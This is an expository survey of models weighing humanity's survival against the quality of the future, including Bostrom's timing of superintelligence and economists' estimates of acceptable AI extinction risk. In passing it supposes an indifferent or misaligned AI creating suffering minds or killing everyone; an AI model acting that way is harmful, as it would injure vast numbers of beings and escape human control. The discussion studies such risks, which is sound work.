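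Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good a "common-sense utopia" would be. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and mostly free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably put this close to the best possible future, but it would fall far short if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-billionth of the maximum value.

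Even a civilisation that spread everywhere might choose the wrong kind of life. Pleasure, knowledge, friendship and getting what we want usually go together today, because health, money and education help with all of them. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill the universe with blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody, which is close to ideal if only experience matters but close to worthless if friendship and understanding matter too. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and with them control of society, and either could be a grave mistake. It could make such mistakes without anyone living there noticing. People in past societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery, and most people today accept the farming of tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions.

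Forethought uses a model to show how one such flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In the model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73 but is worth only 0.033.

| Number of factors | Average value | Chance of exceeding half the maximum |
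|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% |

With five factors, only about one future in 1,330 is worth more than half the maximum. The maximum itself is almost impossible to reach in this model, and the future at the 99.99th percentile is worth about 0.64 of it. If that future is used as the benchmark instead, still only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great, meaning worth more than half the benchmark.

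The assumption that the factors are independent matters much more. A society that thinks carefully enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to get the other questions right. If the five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 17% of the maximum, and about 13% of futures would exceed half the maximum. The number of factors is also a guess, and hardly anyone has a view on whether it should be nearer to 5 or 67. With 67 independent factors, the average would fall below 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum. The model illustrates how good futures could be rare, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how rare they are.

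An online critic of the essay objects instead that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. People might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, mistreat digital minds or punish wrongdoers without limit. If such futures are likely enough, a change that gives humanity more power could do harm even if it raises the chance of a eutopia.

### Surviving and flourishing

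*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the gain from making survival certain with the gain from making surviving futures as good as possible. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century, and surviving futures are on average worth 10% as much as the best possible future. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the maximum. MacAskill says the 80% and 10% figures are close to his own views.

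- If survival were certain, it would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02.
- If every surviving future were the best feasible one, it would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72.

The loss from surviving futures falling short of the best possible one is 36 times as large as the loss from catastrophes. The ratio rises to 361 if survival has a probability of 95% and surviving futures average 5% of the best possible value, and to 9,801 if those figures are 99% and 1%.

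These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. A choice should be judged by how much it changes the chance of survival or the average quality of the future. One extra percentage point of survival adds 0.001, while one extra point of average quality adds 0.008. A programme that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% would therefore be worth as much as one that raised average quality from 10% to 10.25%. It is much easier to imagine how a government might reduce the risk of catastrophe, for instance by restricting dangerous biological research, than to say what would raise average quality. MacAskill calls this difficulty the strongest argument against the approach, and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

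An average of 10% also fits very different spreads of value. Nearly every surviving future might be worth about 10%, or one in ten might be near best and the other nine almost worthless. In the second case, those nine futures would count as existential catastrophes because they would permanently lose most of humanity's potential, so Bostrom's rule would cover preventing them after all. Some defenders of the rule think the world is roughly like this, and expect most permanent mistakes to destroy more than 90% of the future's value.

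### When survival and quality conflict

*Beyond Existential Risk* separates these effects for any single action. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if a person simply wastes the time or money available, and K₀ the average value of the futures without a catastrophe. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if the person acts. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the gain in expected value is

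(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

Forethought calls the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, and the rest its trajectory impact.

In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control and the loss of cultural diversity would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If K₀ is 1 and there are no other risks, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04, yet anyone who aims only to maximise the chance of an OK outcome must support it. The world government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk above 5%.

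The example refutes the rule as a universal principle. Some readers of the paper replied that a rule of thumb doesn't always have to be right and should be compared with other rules people could actually follow. Rival governments might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape the future. This is a good reason to keep the rule for some purposes, such as treaties. But the rule doesn't help someone who already knows that a proposal would slightly increase safety but bring permanent oppression.

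### Whether surviving civilisations converge

The two-cluster picture might still be right if good futures tend to get better. Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations that are good enough would approach the best path over time. On this view, a society that had reached 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%.

Forethought replies with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. They would also have no competitors to force them to improve.

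A more careful version of Bostrom's suggestion starts from the idea that limited resources can satisfy selfish desires. A person can enjoy only so many houses, but someone who wants to help others can always use more resources, even another galaxy's. Even people with weak moral motives would then give almost all of a vast fortune to moral ends. However, unlimited desires need not be good ones. Someone might want endless temples to a favoured god, and if many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Great wealth may well make people more idealistic, but there is little reason to expect them all to have the same ideals, or the right ones.

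### Whether goodness has a ceiling

Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One explanation is that value has a ceiling and a common-sense utopia is near it. If so, almost any decent future would be close to the best possible, and survival would be most of what matters. This explanation concerns how good futures are, not only how to choose between gambles.

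The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the present world is far below it, because otherwise survival would bring little further gain. It would also have to apply to humanity's own contribution rather than to the value of the whole universe. If many alien civilisations exist, humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly, and even a curve that levels off is almost straight over a very short stretch. With a ceiling on that total, twice as many good lives would therefore still be almost exactly twice as good.

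A future's value also depends on how good and bad things combine. On one version of the view, it is the score for all the good things plus the negative score for all the bad things. Suppose one star system of happy people reaches half the ceiling, scoring 0.5, and one system of equally intense misery scores −0.5. A civilisation with 10²² star systems, all wonderful except for one miserable one, then scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is too low for the future to be mostly great.

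Another version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, so the single miserable system makes practically no difference. Forethought accepts that this version makes near-best futures easy to reach, but points out an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, the future is no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system turns it into a mostly-great one.

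Even if value has a ceiling, it does not seem to have a floor. If all the resources of the solar system supported beings in agony, ten times as many such beings would seem about ten times as bad. Without a floor, misery in all 10²² accessible star systems would be 10²² times as bad as misery in one, while happiness in all of them would be hardly better than happiness in one. Forethought calculates that humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of the worst outcome were greater than about one in 10²². The evaluation would therefore still depend mostly on extreme outcomes, specifically the worst ones.

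Someone unsure which view is right cannot easily average across the views. Forethought compares a safer option with a riskier one. The safer option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Suppose a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no ceiling and 0.8 if it has one. Suppose also that the dystopia is as bad as possible, which is −1 on the first two views below and −10,000 on the last.

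| View of value | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, value proportional to resources | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If each view has a probability of one third, the safer option averages 0.53 and the riskier one −332.7. But this average relies on the arbitrary assumption that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. When Forethought instead sets the scales by comparing the views in pairs, the riskier option scores far higher.

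### Whether only the best uses of resources matter

The two-cluster picture can hold without a ceiling on value if the best use of resources is vastly better than all the usual ones. Suppose that ordinary good uses of a star's energy produce on average less than a thousandth as much value as the best use. Any civilisation that doesn't aim for the best use then achieves almost nothing compared with one that does.

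The evidence for such a gap is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure does too. Forethought also asks whether people would swap ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral life for the remainder. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But human brains did not evolve for happiness, so our preferences may be poor evidence of what other minds could feel. MacAskill and Assadi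 remain undecided, which seems right.

Even if the gap is real, the value of the future can fall anywhere in between if different groups control different parts of space. If groups that pursue the best use hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. With an 80% chance of survival, increasing their share to 31% adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to expected value, while raising the chance of survival to 81% adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003.

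A reader of the paper objected that if a great many groups settled space independently, good and bad choices would average out. Every surviving future would then have nearly the same total value, and survival would be the only thing left to influence. That follows if nobody can affect the average, but a decision made before settlement, such as who may claim other star systems, could change the average for all the groups at once.

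Such influence must also last. Forethought thinks arrangements made this century are at least as likely to become permanent as humanity is to go extinct. Empires and ideologies have always faded, and perhaps only extinction is permanent, but an AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check later versions against the original. Groups that settled distant stars might also be able to defend them indefinitely. A critic points out that a permanent effect may not be predictable. Rules for space that people write now might turn out worse than rules written later with better advice. This is a serious problem for attempts to fix the right values in advance, but much less serious for attempts to delay irreversible decisions.

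### An AI with utilitarian aims

A calculation on an online forum gives an extreme estimate of the gap between good and best futures. It compares extinction with two futures shaped by AI. In one, an AI with ordinary human values fills every reachable galaxy with ten billion happy people per star. In the other, an AI uses all available energy to produce happiness, as a utilitarian might want. The author estimated that the utilitarian AI would produce at least 10¹⁵ times as much happiness. Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ computer minds per star is also 10¹⁵ times ten billion humans.

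With these numbers, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the utilitarian AI contributes a million times as much expected value as the other AI would if it were certain. The author concluded that people should give more attention to the probability of this utopia, not only to preventing extinction.

Some commenters objected that the calculation makes the "ordinary" future unreasonably small, because it assumes ten billion people per star, which is fewer than many forecasts for Earth alone. Others thought the best future in the comparison, a universe of simulated brains, sounded dreadful. Several noted that the calculation ignored futures full of suffering.

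The most damaging objection was about mixed values. Suppose an AI devotes half of the universe to maximising happiness, half to some other ambitious goal, and a few planets to people who want ordinary human lives. It produces about half as much happiness as the purely utilitarian AI, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as much as the AI with ordinary values. If the mixed AI has a 10% chance of existing and the pure one a 1% chance, the mixed AI contributes 0.05 of the maximum to expected happiness, compared with 0.01 from the pure one. The author agreed that the original framework was wrong, and replaced the probability of a fully utilitarian AI with the expected share of influence that utilitarian values would have.

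That correction changes what one should aim for. Most people's wishes for their own lives need only a tiny part of the universe, so a compromise could satisfy them and still give a utilitarian most of what they want. Another commenter doubted that powerful agents would share resources this way and thought a single set of aims would probably win. If so, the average share would again depend mostly on which side won.

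### Futures dominated by suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, is the fullest early case for worrying about very bad futures. They define suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Such events can occur even in futures that are good overall. For example, a civilisation of 10³⁵ happy individuals might also contain 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That is only about one in ten billion, but far more than the number of humans who have ever lived.

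Sotala and Gloor (2017) distinguish the risk of a future of suffering from extinction and from "value extinction", in which some humans may survive but an AI runs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. A future of suffering can be much worse than a worthless one, whose value is about zero. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni includes both deliberate cruelty and suffering that arises as a side effect of some other goal among these risks. An AI indifferent to suffering might, for example, run simulations or create workers that suffer if this helped it even slightly. In a conflict, one side might threaten to create suffering because the other side cares about it.

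The effect on the calculation is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 1% chance of a future worth +V, a 0.5% chance of one worth −3V, and otherwise a future worth about zero. The expected value is

0.01 × V + 0.005 × (−3V) = −0.005V

Survival is slightly bad in expectation, even though the good extreme is twice as likely as the bad one, because the bad future is worth less than −2V. If it were worth exactly −2V, the expected value of survival would be zero, and if it were worth −V, the expected value would be +0.005V.

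The factor of three could reflect more beings, more intense feelings, or a moral judgement that suffering matters three times as much as an equal amount of happiness. MacAskill personally estimates that bad things deserve about four to ten times the weight of good ones. At ten times, with equal amounts of happiness and suffering at stake, the total would be positive only if the bad future were less than a tenth as likely as the good one. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is usually more valuable than reducing the risk of large-scale suffering, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common and because suffering risks are hard to reduce.

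A negative total is little help in deciding whether to promote survival. In the example, an extra 0.1 percentage points of survival changes expected value by 0.001 × −0.005V, or −0.000005V. If survival is certain, moving the same 0.1 points from the bad future to a neutral one adds 0.003V, which is 600 times as large. Moving them from a neutral future to the good one adds 0.001V. Whether the total is positive or negative, improving the future matters far more in this example than making survival more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise recommends making terrible outcomes less likely and cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction, rather than opposing them.

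Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the main argument on the other side in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Future people will probably value some things that we value or are indifferent to, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. If they are powerful enough to get what they want, good outcomes should be more common than bad ones. This is a strong reason to doubt that people will pursue misery for its own sake. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they will cause suffering through indifference, since factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, even though hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer.

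Brauner and Grosse-Holz also projected today's world into space, including humans, farm animals and wild animals. The total value was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number, and no measurement can show which method is right. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts as a ten-thousandth of a person by the first method and a hundredth by the second, so the second gives much more weight to the suffering of small wild animals.

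The example above gives extinction a value of zero, which assumes that the universe would then stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that an uncontrolled AI that killed everyone might settle space itself, and that its civilisation could be better or worse than ours. They think it might well be worse, which would be a reason to prevent human extinction even for someone who expects a human future to contain a great deal of suffering.

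Althaus and Gloor think the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, if both count equally, but they reject estimates of a million to one as far too confident. They note that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of it. The median future is therefore less likely to be good than the average suggests, and leaving those few futures out of the sum could reverse the verdict.

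## Calculations that count only people alive today

On a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is the eight billion or so lives it would cut short. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the future population is more than a million times larger. Leaving out later generations therefore makes the loss far smaller, but the evaluation of AI still involves a possible extreme benefit, because AI might let people alive today live for centuries.

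### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk that hope could justify. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. About 170,000 people die every day without it, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

The world's median age is a little over 30 and life expectancy is about 73, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

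(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The formula gives these limits:

| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
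| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a very large extension of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years and nothing else, a risk above one in three would shorten the average life. The limit also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If slower medical progress would give people 700 years anyway, the limit in the first column would fall from 97% to 50%.

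### Who bears the risk

In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. Some readers thought this exposed a serious problem. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than at present, so the launch would pass the test, but hardly anyone would think it right. Yet anyone who cares slightly about later generations should prefer this launch to one with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children.

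Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing randomly chosen people may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the certain version leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others. These replies are reasonable, but they all rely on considerations outside the calculation.

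The average also doesn't show who benefits. If only a tenth of the survivors received the new medicine, survivors as a whole would live 176 years on average, and the limit would be 77%. The other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so any risk would be a loss for them.

### Waiting for safer AI

A launch need not happen now or never. In a second model, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), waiting raises life expectancy until the risk has fallen to

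(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Each year of delay exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. It also removes part of the remaining risk, but that reduction is large only while the risk is large. The formula gives the following delays.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
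| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The best launch date is furthest away when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. Many launches are still extremely dangerous even at the best date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, it is best to launch after 8.8 years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

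Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people discount the future by 3% a year simply because it is later, distant centuries count for little and the best delay rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting and the best delay falls to 5.7 years. Even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 52%, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that life.

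Extra years may also matter less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom models this by raising the number of discounted, quality-weighted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This raises the delay back to about nine years. Without discounting or waiting, a life 35 times as long would count as about 14 times as good, and the original limit would fall only from 97% to 93%.

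That power comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for 1,400 years. Someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be more than twice as good as another 40 years should refuse any risk above 50%.

The pace of safety research may change too. Bostrom expects weeks or months of rapid progress once researchers can study the finished system, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress before it slows. In most versions of this model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, launching only after good results and doing more work after bad ones is better than setting a fixed launch date. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by moving development to less careful countries.

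The best launch date also differs between people. With the same 50% starting risk, 5% yearly progress and no discounting, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor usually have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would instead favour a later launch, because the main danger would then be to the young. Bostrom answers that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

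Better medicine would reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting for superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait would then lead to no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. He treats such a breakthrough as a variation and does not estimate how likely it is, which makes the choice between superintelligence and an early death look starker than it may be.

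Even a small concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, then in the case with a 50% starting risk they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, lowering the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

### What life-years leave out

Most people do have some concern of that kind. They want their children to live well and the world to continue, and many would like to live in a world they understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models count people's wellbeing but largely ignore their other preferences. Häggström thinks that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Launching anyway, on the grounds that they misjudge their own interests, would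 be paternalism with everyone's life at stake. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom considers love for other people, but argues that its effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom acknowledges that some people have this wish, but leaves it out of the models.

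Häggström also finds the choice of subject irresponsible, because policymakers may act on the reckless conclusions even if Bostrom disowns them as merely what follows from one view. Bostrom replies that the title states the restriction to existing people, and that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks the view is worth studying because it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. He also says that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true of most public spending, but it doesn't show that governments are indifferent to extinction.

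In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. But a superintelligence, or the people who control it, might keep others alive in misery. If such lives lasted 1,400 years and were as bad as the good ones were good, a launch would raise expected wellbeing only if the good outcome were at least three percentage points more likely than the bad one. An estimate of extinction risk doesn't show whether that condition is met. More generally, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that a social goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves open much of what would make life good after transformative AI.

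### Why wealth justifies less risk than longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones begins with wealth instead of lifespan. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, but that each year of use also carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of that, or about 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the extra year is worth having.

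As people get richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption, and they should stop when that value reaches ten. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, the value of life reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

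Economists measure how strongly returns diminish with a coefficient called relative risk aversion, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, people should stop using AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If it is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. If each year of AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, people should not start at all, even with logarithmic utility, because the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%.

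The reason is easy to see when the coefficient is 2. The wellbeing from a year of life is then

7 − 1/c

where c is consumption compared with today's. It is 6 at present, and even infinite consumption could raise it only to 7. Nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for that improvement. By contrast, doubling the length of a life doubles the number of years worth 6, and no ceiling on the value of consumption prevents this. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change how many years people live.

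Jones uses a fuller model to calculate the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, and mortality either stays the same or halves.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
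|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Lower mortality explains most of the jump to more than 25%. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual chance of dying brings the total to 2%, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 present years. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A one-in-four chance of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50 years.

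The equivalence between kinds of death can also be questioned. Jones notes that the model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as no better than a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would disagree. The same assumption allowed the uncomfortable lottery in Bostrom's model. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) likewise combines individual mortality and extinction risk in one model, where each gives people a reason to discount the future.

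Jones's fuller model counts people born later, but its combined discount of 2% a year gives a life a thousand years away almost no weight. Lowering the discount to nearly zero can justify either more caution or less, depending on what AI provides. With a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls to 3% if mortality stays the same, but rises to 91% if mortality halves, because all the later generations would live longer too.

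### What it is worth paying to avoid a 1% risk

These results concern whether to use AI at all. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that people will develop AI and calculates how much they should spend to make it safer.

The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. American government agencies put it at about $10 million or more. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones offers this as a rough comparison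 and does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Spending may not improve safety, however much people value it, so the model also needs assumptions about how well the spending works. Jones calculates a baseline and then runs 10 million simulations, drawing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
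| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Relative risk aversion | 2 | fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

In the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the best level averages 8.1%. Spending at least 1% of GDP is best in 65% of them, and spending nothing is best in 33%. The average rises from 8.1% to 20.7% if the risk can be as high as 10%, and to 18.4% if the original range of risk is kept but people give some weight to a future population no larger than today's.

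Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives the approximate condition

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The same is true if the spending works only a fifth as well as in the baseline.

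The 65% is therefore a share of the cases that Jones chose to consider, and nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk. The calculation does show that a case for large spending need not depend on valuing unborn people or on tiny probabilities. A 1% risk to people alive now is enough if money can reduce it reasonably well.

### How the value of life changes the answer

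Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result about whether to build AI at all. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with the 30% a year that an economy run entirely by AI might achieve. With a 3% discount rate and logarithmic utility, a planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction to get the faster growth. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept a risk of only about one in 100,000.

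Jones used the same coefficient and found an acceptable risk of 5% for 10% growth, or 7% for infinite wealth. The gap comes mostly from the value assigned to being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner set the wellbeing from a year of life at 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the minimum for survival. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have 99.998% of the highest possible wellbeing, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is also worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If present consumption is instead seven times the minimum, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption as in Jones's model, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8%. The result of one in 100,000 should therefore not count as strong evidence for near-total caution.

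Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, under logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This would be a terrible hardship at first. But in an economy that grows by 30% a year, cutting consumption to an eighth leaves people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

In reply to Jones's point about longer lives, they accept that AI might reduce other dangers but say it might also increase them, for instance by helping people design diseases. They add that the extinction risk from AI is probably far greater than the other extinction risks it could remove. This reply misses much of Jones's argument, because the gain in Jones's model comes from fewer ordinary deaths. About 1% of people die each year in that model even with no risk of extinction.

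All these models are open to doubt about how often misaligned AI would kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) says that work like Jones's assumes the harm. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case the acceptable probability of misalignment is higher than the acceptable probability of extinction.

### Large stakes without astronomical numbers

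The ratio between 1,400 years and 40 is only 35, yet it can decide an evaluation. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and an 80% chance of merely improving medicine enough to add one year. Compared with the present 40 years, the change in life expectancy is the sum of three parts:

- long life: 0.1 × (1,400 − 40) = +136 years
- extinction: 0.1 × (0 − 40) = −4 years
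- better ordinary medicine: 0.8 × 1 = +0.8 years

The most probable outcome contributes less than 1% of the total gain of 132.8 years. If the good extreme gives people only 60 years, its contribution falls from 136 years to 2. The bad extreme then outweighs it, and the average person loses 1.2 years from the launch, even though the probabilities are the same.

Very small probabilities matter much less here than in the calculations about the far future. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ saves 80 of the eight billion people alive, in expectation, compared with the 100 million lives in Bostrom's 2013 estimate. At $5,000 a life, bed nets could save 80 people for $400,000. To outweigh ordinary benefits on the scale of a whole society, an extreme outcome must therefore have a probability people normally take seriously, such as 1% or 10%.

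For people who care only about those alive today, whether to build AI depends heavily on what they expect it to provide. Someone who expects a cure for ageing can rationally accept a risk that would be absurd to someone who expects only to become rich.

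## How well the probabilities of extreme AI outcomes are known

A calculation about people alive today depends heavily on whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, 1% or far less. Researchers have no past cases to count, so they ask for estimates from people who understand AI or have forecast other events well. These estimates range from practically zero to near certainty.

### What experts expect

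The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were as follows.

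| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

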